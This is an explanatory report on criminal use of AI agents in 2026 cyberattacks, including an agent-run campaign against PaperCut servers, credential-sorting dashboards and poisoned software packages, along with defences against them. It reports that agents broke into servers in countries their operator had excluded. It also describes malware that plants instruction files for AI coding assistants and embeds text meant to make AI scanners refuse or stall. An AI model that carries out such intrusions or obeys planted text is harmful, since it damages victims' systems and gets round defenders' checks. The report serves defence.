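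But no criminal would check 170,000 addresses by hand. A simple script that tested ten addresses a second would finish in under five hours. Defenders run such scripts too. The non-profit Shadowserver Foundation checks web servers across the internet and warns their owners about problems. Its report *CRITICAL* (2021), which it still updates, covers servers that may have a vulnerability, mostly the kind that lets an attacker run programs without logging in. The recipient still has to find out whether the problem is real.

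A more realistic estimate therefore starts with the scanner's results. Suppose, for illustration, that one address in 500 is vulnerable, which is close to the group's success rate with CyberPanel, and that the scanner finds all of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the safe addresses. It would report about 340 real openings and 3,400 false alarms, so only about one result in eleven would be useful. Checking them all by hand at ten minutes each would take about 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work for one person.

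An agent that took over this checking would save hundreds of hours, not tens of thousands, but that is still a lot for a small group. It could also help the attacker reach more systems before their owners install fixes.

Running the scanner first also saves money. In Anthropic's sample printout, a small programming job cost about three US cents. At that price, running an agent once on each of the 170,000 addresses would cost about $5,000, while running it only on the scanner's results would cost a little over $100. Real costs depend on the model and on how many steps each check takes. Unit 42 thinks the lone operator let the agent narrow its targets to save computing power, which would explain why the agent sampled about 100 of the 25,209 systems in China.

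Neither sum allows for the agent's mistakes. If it discarded a tenth of the real openings, the attacker would lose 34 and probably never find out. If it let some false alarms through, someone would waste time on attacks that could not work. A criminal attacking strangers at random can tolerate both errors because there are always more addresses to try, but one targeting a particular company might miss the only way in.

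### Following stolen credentials to new victims

Attackers can also find victims through stolen credentials, which let them log in to organisations whose systems have no flaw for a scan to find. Infostealers often record the address of the site where each password works. An API key, which lets one program use another company's service, may not contain its owner's name, but the service will often show whose account it is once somebody uses the key. Each working credential can therefore lead to an organisation that the attacker had never thought of attacking.

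A cloud account may also contain program code with other passwords and keys, some of which may belong to suppliers or customers. The thousands of third-party credentials taken in the six-hour theft could have given the attacker a new list of possible victims.

As with scan results, most of the work with stolen credentials is sorting them. Some have expired, some are duplicates, and others open test accounts with nothing in them. A script can check whether a key still works. An agent could also read what the account contains and judge which organisation it belongs to and whether it is worth more attention. An access seller has to answer those questions before setting a price.

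Keys for AI services have become part of this trade. According to SentinelOne's *The Convergence of Cloud Secrets & AI Risk*, a thief with such a key may be able to reach the private data that a company's models process, as well as employees' prompts and the answers. SentinelOne sells security products, and it is describing what could happen. The thief's access depends on the key's permissions, and some keys only let the holder run a model at the owner's expense.

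The best evidence that criminals have built an agent system around stolen credentials is Recon, a command-and-control server that GTIG found. Attackers use this kind of server to direct their tools. Like UAT-10147's server, Recon had a directory that outsiders could open.

The files on the server included instructions and memory for agents. In a search that lasts weeks, memory could be as useful as a better model, because an agent without it might keep checking the same systems.

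Shortly after GTIG identified the server, the open directory became a live dashboard. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the dashboard was built to organise, validate and manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets in real time, including API keys for cloud and AI services. The timing suggests that GTIG found Recon while its owners were still building it or just after they finished.

The 23,800 total is for secrets, not victims, and one careless company can leak hundreds of keys. The dashboard had a function for validating secrets, which implies that its owners did not expect all of them to work, but there is no published figure for how many did. It is also unclear how many of the secrets the agents collected themselves, since the owners could have bought some or loaded them from earlier thefts. The instruction files show how the owners wanted agents to work, but do not record what the agents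 did.

GTIG did not connect Recon to the six-hour theft. Both cases appeared in the same tracker and involved instruction files and large numbers of stolen credentials, but these similarities are too general to prove a link.

The dashboard also suggests that Recon's owners did not leave everything to agents. An agent can read a plain list of keys, so it has little use for a visual display. The owners probably wanted to look through the secrets themselves, much as the access seller CloudSEK described reviewed a file of hacked devices, and decide which to use or sell.

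## What do agents do when an attack step fails?

Agents can adapt when a step fails, but the public accounts of the six-hour credential theft include no example of this. The record is much fuller for an August and September 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a print management program. The operator left a server open to the internet, and investigators recovered the attack tools, the target lists and the agents' working notes.

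### Why retries help less than they seem to

An intrusion is a chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. If an attack has six steps and each succeeds 70% of the time, all six will succeed in only about 12% of runs (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.118).

If the attacker can try each step three times, and the tries are independent, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). All six steps then succeed in about 85% of runs (0.973⁶ ≈ 0.849).

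Retrying an attack step helps much less than it would if each attempt had an independent chance of success, which is rarely the case. A second try may well work after a dropped connection, but if the owner has installed a fix, the exploit will keep failing for the same reason.

The result changes a lot if some obstacles are permanent. Suppose that at each step 20% of targets have an obstacle that retrying can't overcome, and the other failures are bad luck. The first try still works 70% of the time, but three tries raise this only to just under 80%, and the whole chain succeeds in about 26% of runs. Tries beyond the third add almost nothing. If the attacker found a way round half of the permanent obstacles, the chain's success rate would roughly double, to a little over 50%.

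A script can handle the repetition, so an agent is useful mainly for working out why a step failed and changing the method. It can also give up on a target, as the lone operator's agent did with Langflow. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes the agent's reasoning, in which it judged itself "stuck".

### Who attacked PaperCut

PaperCut NG and PaperCut MF let an organisation track, charge for and manage printing. Many customers run them on their own servers. On Windows the software has very high privileges by default, and it usually connects to Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts and computers. An attacker who takes over a print server may therefore be able to reach much of the organisation's network.

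The attackers combined two flaws. One let them change PaperCut's settings without logging in, and the other let them use those settings to run their own programs on the server.

Several attackers exploited these flaws, and the first ones started before there was a fix. Arctic Wolf's *Active Exploitation of Two Chained PaperCut NG/MF Vulnerabilities* (2026) dates the first attacks to 26 August. Huntress' *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a break-in that day that lasted less than two minutes. The intruder did little more than check which user account and operating system the server was running. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that intruders installed two legitimate remote-access programs in other cases. eSentire's *PaperCut MF Zero-Day Intrusion* describes another case, with different tools, including a tampered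 Copilot program. The security company watchTowr, which runs decoy PaperCut servers, recorded more than 1,000 attempts. It saw mass scanning at first, then targeted attacks by a few groups and finally a person working by hand.

PaperCut published a warning and its first emergency fix on 27 August. The operator using the agents began work on 31 August, so the attack exploited known flaws and was not a zero-day. Even so, many owners could not yet fully protect themselves by patching. According to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), the first two emergency fixes were incomplete. PaperCut released the third on 1 September, the day the agents began their mass attack. Of the roughly 2,500 installations that Huntress tracks, 47% were running version 23 or older, which had no fix in late August.

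On 5 September, The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PaperCut Flaws to Steal Credentials From Schools and Universities* (2026) described intrusions that Arctic Wolf had seen in the United States and Europe. The attackers explored the servers, created administrator accounts and collected credentials. At least some of these intrusions were part of the campaign by the operator who used AI agents, although they could look like the work of a separate group operating by hand. The attackers used the same server address and invented account name that investigators later tied to that operator. Arctic Wolf also saw connections to another address, which could belong to the same operator or to someone else.

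### From an empty folder to the first victim

The security company GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of sensors that attract and record attacks, had been watching the operator's server since early July. GreyNoise (2026) describes the operator as probably Russian-speaking. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex harness but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

GreyNoise's log for 31 August includes these events, in Universal Time:

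1. At 14:44 the operator set up a workspace, then downloaded PaperCut's warning and copies of the software from before and after the fix. The operator also searched for exploits that other people had published.
2. By 15:54 the work had moved on to comparing the two versions and developing exploits. The operator tested these on patched and unpatched servers in Africa.
3. At 16:04 the operator received a request for permission to continue. About five minutes later there was a tool that could check many servers at once, and it soon listed 462 that might be vulnerable.
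4. By 16:26, after two rounds of changes to the tool, the list had grown to 1,005 addresses.
5. At 16:35 the operator set up a private test laboratory with a vulnerable PaperCut server and an Active Directory server. Eight fake users followed half an hour later.
6. At 18:39 the operator ran code on a real victim's server, in Australia.

Comparing the old and new versions of a program is an old technique for finding flaws. A fix changes particular parts of the program, so the differences show roughly where the flaw was. Software makers can't easily release a fix without revealing this to attackers, and an agent that can read code quickly is well suited to using it.

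The laboratory also made failed exploits easier to diagnose. When an exploit fails against a stranger's server, the attacker may see only a blank page or a dropped connection. In a laboratory, the attacker can also read the server's logs, restart it and try again without alerting anyone. An agent can use this extra information to work out a repair. The fake users presumably gave the credential-stealing tools credentials to find.

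The security company Blackpoint recovered many of the operator's files and describes them in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*. In these files, notes from the laboratory stage record that nobody had yet tried to run code on a public system. This seems to conflict with the tests in Africa, but both accounts can be right if those tests only checked whether the servers had the flaw.

The log shows that the operator went from an empty workspace to a first victim in three hours and 55 minutes, which supports the claim of under four hours. But the same server had been used in attacks on several other companies' products since July, and information about the PaperCut flaws was already public. Rapid7 had published a technical description on 28 August, and by 31 August there was a ready-made version of the attack for Metasploit, a widely used collection of exploits. The agents helped turn this public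 information into a working attack, but they did not discover the flaws.

### The agents' notes

Blackpoint stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced it to the operator's address, where it found a folder that anyone could open. The folder held several generations of attack code and dated Markdown notes. The notes listed what was finished, what was blocked, what to try next and where to find the relevant files.

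Some entries read like an assistant's reports on work it did for someone else. One records a task "requested by user", and another a long scan "interrupted by user". A summary file carried the main points from one session to the next, so an agent that started with an empty context window could continue where the last one had stopped. Blackpoint also found a program for coordinating several agents and an add-on that gives agents long-term memory.

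The interrupted scan shows how the notes worked. An early version of the checking tool ran a slow test on every address, including many that probably did not belong to PaperCut servers. After the user stopped the scan, the notes listed three changes: add a quick check for signs of PaperCut, wait less time for each reply, and run the slow test only on machines that passed the quick check. A later program ran quick checks on up to 80 machines at a time. An ordinary script could have resumed the slow scan, but a person would have had to redesign it.

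In October, the security company Hunt.io examined the same server again and found three open folders, which it describes in *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026). Their contents included exploit code, packaged information about victims and a file of standing instructions for the agents.

### Sorting the failures

On 1 September the main attack program received a list of 517 targets. A companion script could work on 200 of them at once and retry only the failures for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint points out that this was ordinary automation.

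The files also contained an analysis from that day of 291 failed targets, sorted by cause:

| What went wrong | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack reached its final trigger, but the expected output never appeared | 161 |
| The attacker's command ran, but it failed to create an administrator account | 60 |
| PaperCut did not accept the changed settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other problems | 2 |

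Only the 12 timeouts, about 4% of the total, are clearly failures that might go away on their own. More than half of the targets failed with the same symptom. They may not all have had the same cause, but repeating the attack 100 times would probably have produced the same result on most of them.

The notes further divided the 60 failures to create an account by cause. On 19 servers, Windows refused permission. At least 17 could not reach the organisation's Active Directory system in the way the attack expected. Seven were not Windows machines, so the Windows command did not exist there. Two failed while looking up an account, and the remaining 15 had less common problems. Each group needed a different response, and retrying could not have helped on the seven non-Windows servers.

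The operator's tools used this information to build narrower lists. One program picked out the targets with a particular failure, so the next run could use a method meant for them. Other lists separated Windows servers from Linux servers, and machines on a larger network from standalone ones.

There were also several methods to choose from. When the operator's own exploit proved unreliable, the project added the Metasploit version. Hunt.io found that the operator had also tested a way into PaperCut through a different part of the software, but this method worked only where the owner had set weak access controls.

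The same was true deeper inside a victim's network. The main goal there was to become a domain administrator, which gives control over the accounts and computers in an Active Directory network. GreyNoise saw that the agents sometimes used administrator credentials they found on the print server, and sometimes exploited two unpatched flaws from 2021. In other cases, PaperCut was already running with domain administrator privileges, so the agents only had to add an account of their own.

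It is hard to tell how many more victims this troubleshooting gave the operator. Blackpoint gives results for only a few repairs. After one repair let the tools detect servers that accepted only encrypted web connections, the next run completed the attack on eight more targets, a small gain for a campaign of this size. GreyNoise's figures suggest that the agents broke into up to 217 servers on 2 September, after some of the failure analysis. The repairs cannot explain all of these break-ins, because the target list was still growing.

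Attacks on many difficult targets also remained unfinished. On 3 September, the operator's files listed 398 systems that still seemed worth pursuing for access to Active Directory. Attacks on 367 of these had failed or were incomplete, and attacks on the other 31 lacked a late step in collecting credentials.

### Mistakes in the agents' own code

Some of the failures came from the project's own code and had nothing to do with the victims' servers. Blackpoint describes several.

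The attack had worked on a small scale, but when the Metasploit version ran against many targets at once, most copies failed because every copy tried to use the same network port on the operator's machine. A port is a numbered channel for connections, and normally only one program can listen on each. Giving each target its own port solved the problem.

In another case, adding a new feature accidentally removed an earlier repair from part of the program. The missing repair was discovered during a later review and restored. Human programmers make this mistake too, and it becomes more likely when a program changes many times in a few days.

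A faulty success check was potentially worse, because it could lead an agent to stop working on a target it had never reached, with no error that might prompt it to look again. The tool treated a certain phrase in its output as proof that it had opened a connection to a victim. But the phrase also appeared in the tool's own instructions, so the check could report success before any connection existed. According to the notes, a person or an agent eventually noticed the problem and changed the check to require a real connection.

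The operator also made the opposite mistake of breaking into networks and then partly losing track of them. An audit in early September found 58 successful results missing from the folders for finished work. Of these, 27 were complete and 31 needed another step.

The files do not show who made each correction. GreyNoise logged one bug on 1 September as "found and fixed automatically", after which the agents went on collecting credentials. It also told SC Media that nearly all the tasks were autonomous, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions" (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, 2026). Blackpoint thinks AI was deeply involved in the repairs but does not consider the campaign fully autonomous, and it could not identify the model behind every change.

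### Checking the numbers

The mass attack began at 08:30 on 1 September. GreyNoise reports that the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The total for the first hour was 78, far below the roughly 1,500 that this rate would have produced. The operator had opened hundreds of connections at the start, so many of the first results probably arrived together.

The last break-in that GreyNoise logged came on the afternoon of 2 September, about 31 hours after the start. Over the whole period, the attackers broke into an average of roughly 14 servers an hour. That is still fast, but ordinary automation could have matched it, so the speed is weak evidence of what the agents contributed.

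GreyNoise also writes of "hundreds of AI agents" but doesn't explain how it counted them. Blackpoint describes an ordinary program that handled up to 200 targets at once. Some of the apparent agents may have been copies of this program, controlled by far fewer agents.

The total of 440 servers matches GreyNoise's tables by country and by industry. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that owned them. Some organisations had more than one server, and 15 servers had no known owner. The country table has 48 entries, as GreyNoise says, but one is Puerto Rico, so the servers were in 47 countries and one US territory. Schools, universities and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the servers, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than a particular interest in education.

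All 440 count as compromised because the attacker could run code on them. Far fewer reached the later stages:

| Stage | Servers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker ran code | 440 | 100% |
| Attacker collected credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Attacker took secrets from the operating system or network | 147 | 33% |
| Attacker became a domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

Failed steps caused only part of this drop. GreyNoise notes that the operator left some victims alone for days after breaking in. The 3% is therefore not a fair measure of how often the agents would have succeeded if they had tried everywhere. When they did become domain administrators, it took them between five and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school.

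GreyNoise's figures contain a small contradiction. According to its log, the operator became a domain administrator at the first Australian victim on the evening of 31 August, but the country table shows no domain administrator access in Australia. GreyNoise may have left that victim out of the column or assigned it to another country, so the total could be 13 instead of 12.

Hunt.io counted 2,165 attempts in the logs it recovered but only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which an attacker can type commands and see the replies. The total of 440 could still be correct, because running a single command on a server is easier than keeping a session open. Hunt.io's files also came only from the operator's main server, and the operator used another to carry out the attacks. The files included packaged data on 46 Active Directory networks, and 45 targets had working hidden connections back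 to the operator when Hunt.io captured the files.

Hunt.io and GreyNoise both give 1,005 as the size of an early target list, but they took the number from the same operator's files, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. The attacks that Blackpoint and Arctic Wolf saw on victims' servers are better evidence that the campaign was real.

### Victims in countries the operator wanted to avoid

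The operator had a list of 28 countries not to attack. It began with Russia, China and Hong Kong and included most of the former Soviet republics, Iran, Brazil, Turkey, South Africa and several other African countries. According to GreyNoise, the list came from earlier campaigns, and the operator applied it on the evening of 31 August, before the mass attack.

The agents still broke into servers in eight of the excluded countries, according to GreyNoise's table: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. These 20 servers are about 5% of the total. One of the 12 cases in which the attacker became a domain administrator was in South Africa. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) also lists Russia among the excluded countries with victims, but GreyNoise's table shows none there.

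GreyNoise calls this "Agents Gone Wild" but says it does not know the cause. Blackpoint's findings suggest some less dramatic explanations. An ordinary program applied the country list using a database that estimates a server's location from its address, and such databases make mistakes. The operator's tools also kept merging old and new target lists, and some addresses may have entered after the filter had run. An agent may also have lost the instruction when its harness summarised a long session. None of the published evidence shows an agent considering the rule and deciding to break it.

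Later notes included an instruction for the agents to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new lists. All four were already among the 28 countries, so somebody had probably noticed that the filter wasn't working. By then it may have been too late for the operator to avoid trouble with the police. Russian-speaking criminals often avoid victims in former Soviet countries so as not to attract the local police, and even one server in Kazakhstan could do that.

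### Was the operator after money?

GreyNoise says it is unclear whether the operator meant to pass the access to other criminals or use it directly, for example to steal data or install ransomware. It reports no ransom demand and does not link the operator to a known criminal group or government.

The circumstances fit crime for money fairly well. The operator attacked whatever organisations ran PaperCut, and nearly half of the servers belonged to schools, universities and similar bodies, which would be an odd selection for most spies. The operator also packaged each victim's network separately with a way back in, which would suit someone selling access. Help Net Security reports that affiliates of the Clop and LockBit ransomware groups broke into PaperCut servers in 2023 through earlier flaws. But a state-backed group could also collect access widely and decide later which networks to keep.

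## Which defences do agents get past, and which still work?

Agents do most harm to defences that need time to work. According to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency, attackers have used ready-made agent systems in many incidents at American public bodies and infrastructure operators. Like GTIG, CISA found that attackers were using the same techniques and targeting the same flaws as before. The difference is that they reach more organisations and try more ways in.

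Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) gives a similar account of one such system, an open-source framework for security testing. Attackers used ARTEX to speed up scanning, credential attacks and attacks on websites. Several of the groups Microsoft names work for states, so the report is better evidence of what the tool does than of who uses it for money.

### Blocking bad addresses

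Many organisations use blocklists of internet addresses that have recently sent attacks. These work well against someone who attacks from the same server for weeks, but badly against an address with a clean record. In the six-hour credential theft, the agents scanned from a victim's own cloud. Blocking the cloud provider's whole range of addresses would also cut off every legitimate service there.

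Attackers could get round blocklists without agents. *Dual-Mode Citrix Gateway Reconnaissance* (hrbrmstr and Orbie, 2026) describes a scanning campaign that looked for Citrix login pages from more than 63,000 home IP addresses and Amazon's cloud in less than a week. There were 111,834 sessions, an average of fewer than two per home IP address, so the scanner had usually finished with an address by the time a defender blocked it.

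Defenders can instead judge traffic by what it does. GreyNoise's *Swarming Against Citrix 0-Day Exploitation* describes an attack on 24 September 2026 against a Citrix NetScaler Gateway, which staff use to log in to their company's network from outside. The attack used a zero-day, so nobody had written a rule to recognise that flaw, but GreyNoise's behavioural rules still labelled the traffic malicious within seconds.

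GreyNoise has not published the details of the attack, so it is unclear which behaviour led to its detection. In general, a new flaw changes how attackers get in more than what they do next. They still have to run a command, read a protected file or make the machine connect to a server they control, and defenders can write rules to look for those actions.

This is good evidence that behavioural detection can catch an unknown exploit, but it is only one success, and GreyNoise sells the service. The target was also a sensor in GreyNoise's network, where attacks are easier to spot because nobody has a legitimate reason to log in. A real gateway may have thousands of users, some of whom behave oddly. GreyNoise does not say how often its rules miss an attack, and it does not link this attack to an AI agent.

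Behavioural detection can also make blocklists more useful. Once a sensor has caught an attacker, other organisations can use a shared blocklist to block the attacker's address before the attacker reaches them. This helps if the attacker reuses the address, as the PaperCut operator did, but does little against an attacker who uses 63,000 home connections.

### Waiting for a person to look

Most organisations take days to discover an intruder. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports medians of about nine days for organisations that found the intruder themselves and 25 days for those told by someone outside. Long espionage cases raise these medians, but even nine days is 36 times as long as a six-hour campaign.

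According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), 44% of ransomware victims first learned of the break-in from the attackers.

A security team watching its alerts can still fall behind. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes intrusions with more than 270 commands in an hour. If an analyst took 20 minutes to read the first alert and decide it was serious, the agent could have run another 90 commands in that time. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports that attackers using the ARTEX framework gained high privileges in under three hours.

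Mandiant advises security teams to treat minor alerts as critical, because a routine piece of malware may be the first sign of a much larger attack. But busy teams already have more alerts than they can read. As a partial solution, Mandiant suggests giving staff a fixed set of approved programs, so that anything else stands out, and reviewing related alerts together instead of one by one.

Software can also end a suspicious session, cut a machine off from the network or suspend an account before a person has looked. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a company has 50,000 logins a day and its software wrongly flags one in a thousand. Making those 50 people log in again will annoy them, but shutting down whatever server they were using may do the company more damage than most intruders would. It therefore makes sense to automate the steps that are easy to undo and leave the rest to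 people.

Agents leave obvious traces that should help defenders. In ARTEX intrusions, Huntress found repeated odd strings of characters and internal identifiers that the framework had leaked. These signs are useful now, but an attacker can remove them by editing the framework. The pace of the commands is harder to hide because the attacker would have to slow down, though administrators' scripts can also run hundreds of commands in an hour.

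Mandiant recommends comparing activity with what is normal for the account or device. Its examples are unusual bulk requests to a cloud service and strange use of a token that connects two companies' software. A token that has fetched ten customer records a day for a year and suddenly fetches 100,000 is suspicious whether a person, a script or an agent is using it. An organisation must first know what its normal activity looks like, and many small ones do not.

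### Patching before the attack

Once a fix is out, attackers can study it, as the PaperCut operator did, so owners need to install it quickly. The best-known measure of how long they have is Mandiant's "time to exploit", the average number of days between the release of a fix and the first known attack, counting only flaws that attackers used. An attack ten days before the fix counts as −10.

Help Net Security gives the figures for 2018, 2024 and 2025, and Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives those in between:

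| Year | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

AI agents cannot explain most of this fall. The average had already dropped 58 days by 2023, and Mandiant did not see AI as the direct cause of breaches even in 2025. The series ends before the criminal cases of 2026, so it cannot yet show whether agents have made things worse.

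The −7 average combines flaws that attackers used before a fix was available with flaws they used afterwards, so it doesn't mean that patching is always too late. If attackers used nine flaws five days after the fix and one flaw 115 days before it, the average would be −7, even though owners had five days to patch nine of the ten.

The 2023 data show the same mixture. Of the 138 flaws Mandiant looked at, attackers first used 97 as zero-days and 41 as known flaws. The average time to exploitation was five days even though the zero-days could only pull it down, so the known flaws must have averaged roughly two weeks or more.

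The dates are uncertain. According to an older Google Cloud analysis, the date of the first attack is often not public, and some attacks probably went unnoticed for a while. Both make attackers look slower than they were.

Other companies measure different things under similar names. Rapid7 (2026) uses the median time from a flaw's publication, whether or not there is a fix, to its appearance on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA may add a flaw well after the first attack. A few extreme cases also affect a median much less than an average. The two figures therefore should not be compared directly.

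Patching still protects many owners. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, describes a flaw in Citrix NetScaler that let attackers bypass the login. The flaw became public on 19 August 2026. By 3 September, after somebody had published a working demonstration, the security company Previdian had recorded the first attempts to use it. Owners who patched within two weeks were probably safe, although Previdian's sensors may have missed earlier attacks. On 7 September, CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Vulnerability in NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026) still urged owners to install the fix immediately.

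A fix still helps after a zero-day attack, as in the SAP NetWeaver case. Help Net Security reports that three more groups attacked SharePoint Server after Microsoft released a fix in 2025.

Organisations have fewer urgent patches to install than the number of security bulletins suggests. Rapid7 counted 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, about twice as many as the year before. That is only about three a week across all products, and no organisation runs all of them. CISA tells organisations to patch the riskiest flaws first.

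### Taking systems off the open internet

When a flaw has no fix, or only an incomplete one as in the PaperCut campaign, owners can block public access to the system. A company might let staff open its print server only from the office network or after logging in to a gateway. An attacker scanning the internet would then get no answer from the server, however good their agent was and even if they had a zero-day.

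CISA's first recommendation is to keep servers unreachable from the public internet. Mandiant's cases support this, because the three flaws its investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days in internet-facing business servers. Prompt patching would not have stopped the first attacks on SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite or SharePoint, but making a server unreachable to outsiders would have protected it from direct attack. This argument is strong, though it is inferred from how the attacks worked and not from an experiment.

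Some systems, though, have to be reachable from the internet. Staff who work from home need a gateway, and the gateway may have a flaw, as the Citrix cases show. Taking a server off the internet also does not protect it from an intruder already inside the network. An owner who moves 20 servers behind one gateway has one exposed system to patch and watch instead of 20, but a flaw in that gateway could put all 20 servers at risk.

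### Poisoned packages

These defences help little if an organisation installs the malware itself. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that others publish for anyone to use, and their tools often fetch new versions automatically. Google tracks a financially motivated group called TeamPCP, or UNC6780, that has exploited this since late 2025.

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes the method as a cycle. The group gets into a project that publishes a popular tool and adds malware to the tool. When other developers install it, the malware steals their credentials. Some of those developers publish their own tools, which the group can then poison too. A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud automated part of this cycle. In March 2026 the group poisoned LiteLLM, which connects programs to more than 100 language models, and the security company CloudSEK found that the attack took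 secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

TeamPCP's known attacks mostly used conventional malware, and where AI tools were involved, they were mainly targets. GTIG told The Hacker News that the group's credential stealer, Dustmaker, replaced an earlier program called Sandclock from April 2026, and that only Dustmaker includes techniques aimed at AI.

One of Dustmaker's methods defeats checks on where a package came from. Many projects build and publish their packages on temporary machines at GitHub, which hold a publishing token. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Dustmaker took these tokens from the machines' memory, so the group could publish poisoned versions that passed automated trust checks. The checks could confirm that a package came through the right channel, but not who had sent it.

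Dustmaker also adds or changes files in the hidden folders that AI coding assistants keep inside a project. These folders fill up with settings and notes that few developers read, so an extra file attracts little attention. An assistant may also treat some of these files as instructions, so an attacker could use them to influence what it does. Developers can reduce the risk by reviewing changes to these files as carefully as changes to the program's code.

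The malware also contains text intended to mislead language models that check code for threats. Schneier (2026) explains in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* that a carelessly designed scanner passes the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. The model may then refuse to continue, or become confused, before it reaches the harmful part.

Older scanners, which search for known patterns or run the code in isolation and record what it does, are not affected by text written for a language model. Defenders can therefore run those checks first. It would also be sensible to treat a model's refusal to read a file as suspicious rather than as a clean result.

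The main new protection against poisoned packages is a delay. In late July, GitHub added a three-day "cooldown" to its automatic updating tool in direct response to TeamPCP, according to KrebsOnSecurity. The tool waits before fetching a new version, which gives security companies and the package's maintainers time to find and remove a bad one. But urgent security fixes may need to skip the wait. The cooldown also depends on somebody examining new packages straight away, and it doesn't stop malware that stays hidden for longer than three days. No one has published figures on how many infections it has prevented.

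### The arrests in Australia

On 26 August 2026, police in Perth arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports a combined 14 charges. ACS's *Australian youths charged over cybercrime syndicate* adds that US prosecutors announced an indictment against the younger man, whom the FBI calls the group's leader. Neither man had been convicted when the reports appeared.

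At a press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), police said they believed the malicious code may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of more than half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put victims' repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. CloudSEK's count for LiteLLM alone is higher than the police total for organisations, but the police were giving a minimum and had only begun to examine the 100 terabytes they had seized at one address.

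The arrests may have removed important members, but they are unlikely to end this kind of attack. Larsen of GTIG told KrebsOnSecurity that TeamPCP was a community of individually skilled people, not a crew with a single operator. Its self-described spokesman, whom KrebsOnSecurity identifies as the younger man, claimed he stopped committing crimes for the group in March and said someone else had taken over.

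The source code for a version of Shai-Hulud has been public since May. TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used it in the largest attack. GTIG expects other criminals to copy the group's methods.

Police work is also slow compared with the attacks. The investigations began in April, so the arrests took more than four months.

### Making stolen credentials worth less

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a large collection of them. Suppose agents steal login tokens at a steady rate for six hours, each token lasts one hour, and the thief sells them all at the end. Only tokens stolen in the last hour could still work, and on average half of those would have expired too. About one in twelve would therefore be usable at the sale, and none an hour later. Nearly all permanent keys stolen the same way would still work.

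Short token lifetimes protect well against resale, but much less well against agents that use each token as soon as they steal it. A program that needs 30 seconds can easily use a token with 30 minutes left, and Dustmaker's thefts from GitHub's machines show that temporary credentials are worth stealing. An intruder who stays on the machine can also take the next token when it arrives.

Narrow permissions help in both cases. A key that can only add files to one folder is of little use to a thief, however quickly they act. Mandiant recommends removing permissions that cover everything in an account, giving administrators their powers only when they need them, and automatically replacing all stored secrets on a schedule.

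Replacing keys on a schedule makes a stolen key useless even if nobody notices the theft. Revocation means cancelling a key after it has been stolen, so the owner first has to know about the theft. Many owners of the 23,800 secrets on the Recon server probably didn't know their secrets were there.

When the owner does know, speed matters, and software can cancel thousands of keys faster than staff can. It also has to cancel tokens and browser sessions, which Mandiant warns often keep working after the user has logged out. An organisation that only changes a password may leave the thief's session open.

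CISA also recommends phishing-resistant two-factor authentication, in which the second check is usually a device that responds only to the genuine website. Accounts without a second check were involved in 43.9% of the incidents Rapid7 saw in 2025, according to its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026).

That figure suggests that the second check helps, but does not measure how well it works. If 44% of all accounts had no second check, we would expect the same figure even if the check made no difference. To measure the effect, Rapid7 would need to compare victims with similar organisations that escaped. There is still good reason to believe the check helps, because a criminal with only a password must find a way past it to log in. It does not help against a thief who has stolen a token from a session in which the user has already passed the check, or a key that one program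 uses to log in to another.

### Limiting the bill

When criminals run agents on a victim's cloud account, a spending limit caps the owner's loss. It can also stop the agents if it cuts off the service. Many cloud budgets only send a warning, which is of little use if nobody reads it until morning.

A general spending limit may not catch such small amounts. Le Monde Informatique reports that the AI for some ARTEX campaigns cost up to $1,500, which a large company could spend in an hour without noticing. Separate limits for each project or key would work better, because $1,500 would stand out on an account that normally spends $20. A limit of zero on AI services that a project never uses would work even better.

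Spending limits do not protect data, because a thief can copy a database of passwords for a few cents. There are no published figures on how often limits have stopped an agent, so the case for them rests on how they work. They cost little to set up, but a limit that is too low can shut down a legitimate service on a busy day.

### Do defenders need agents too?

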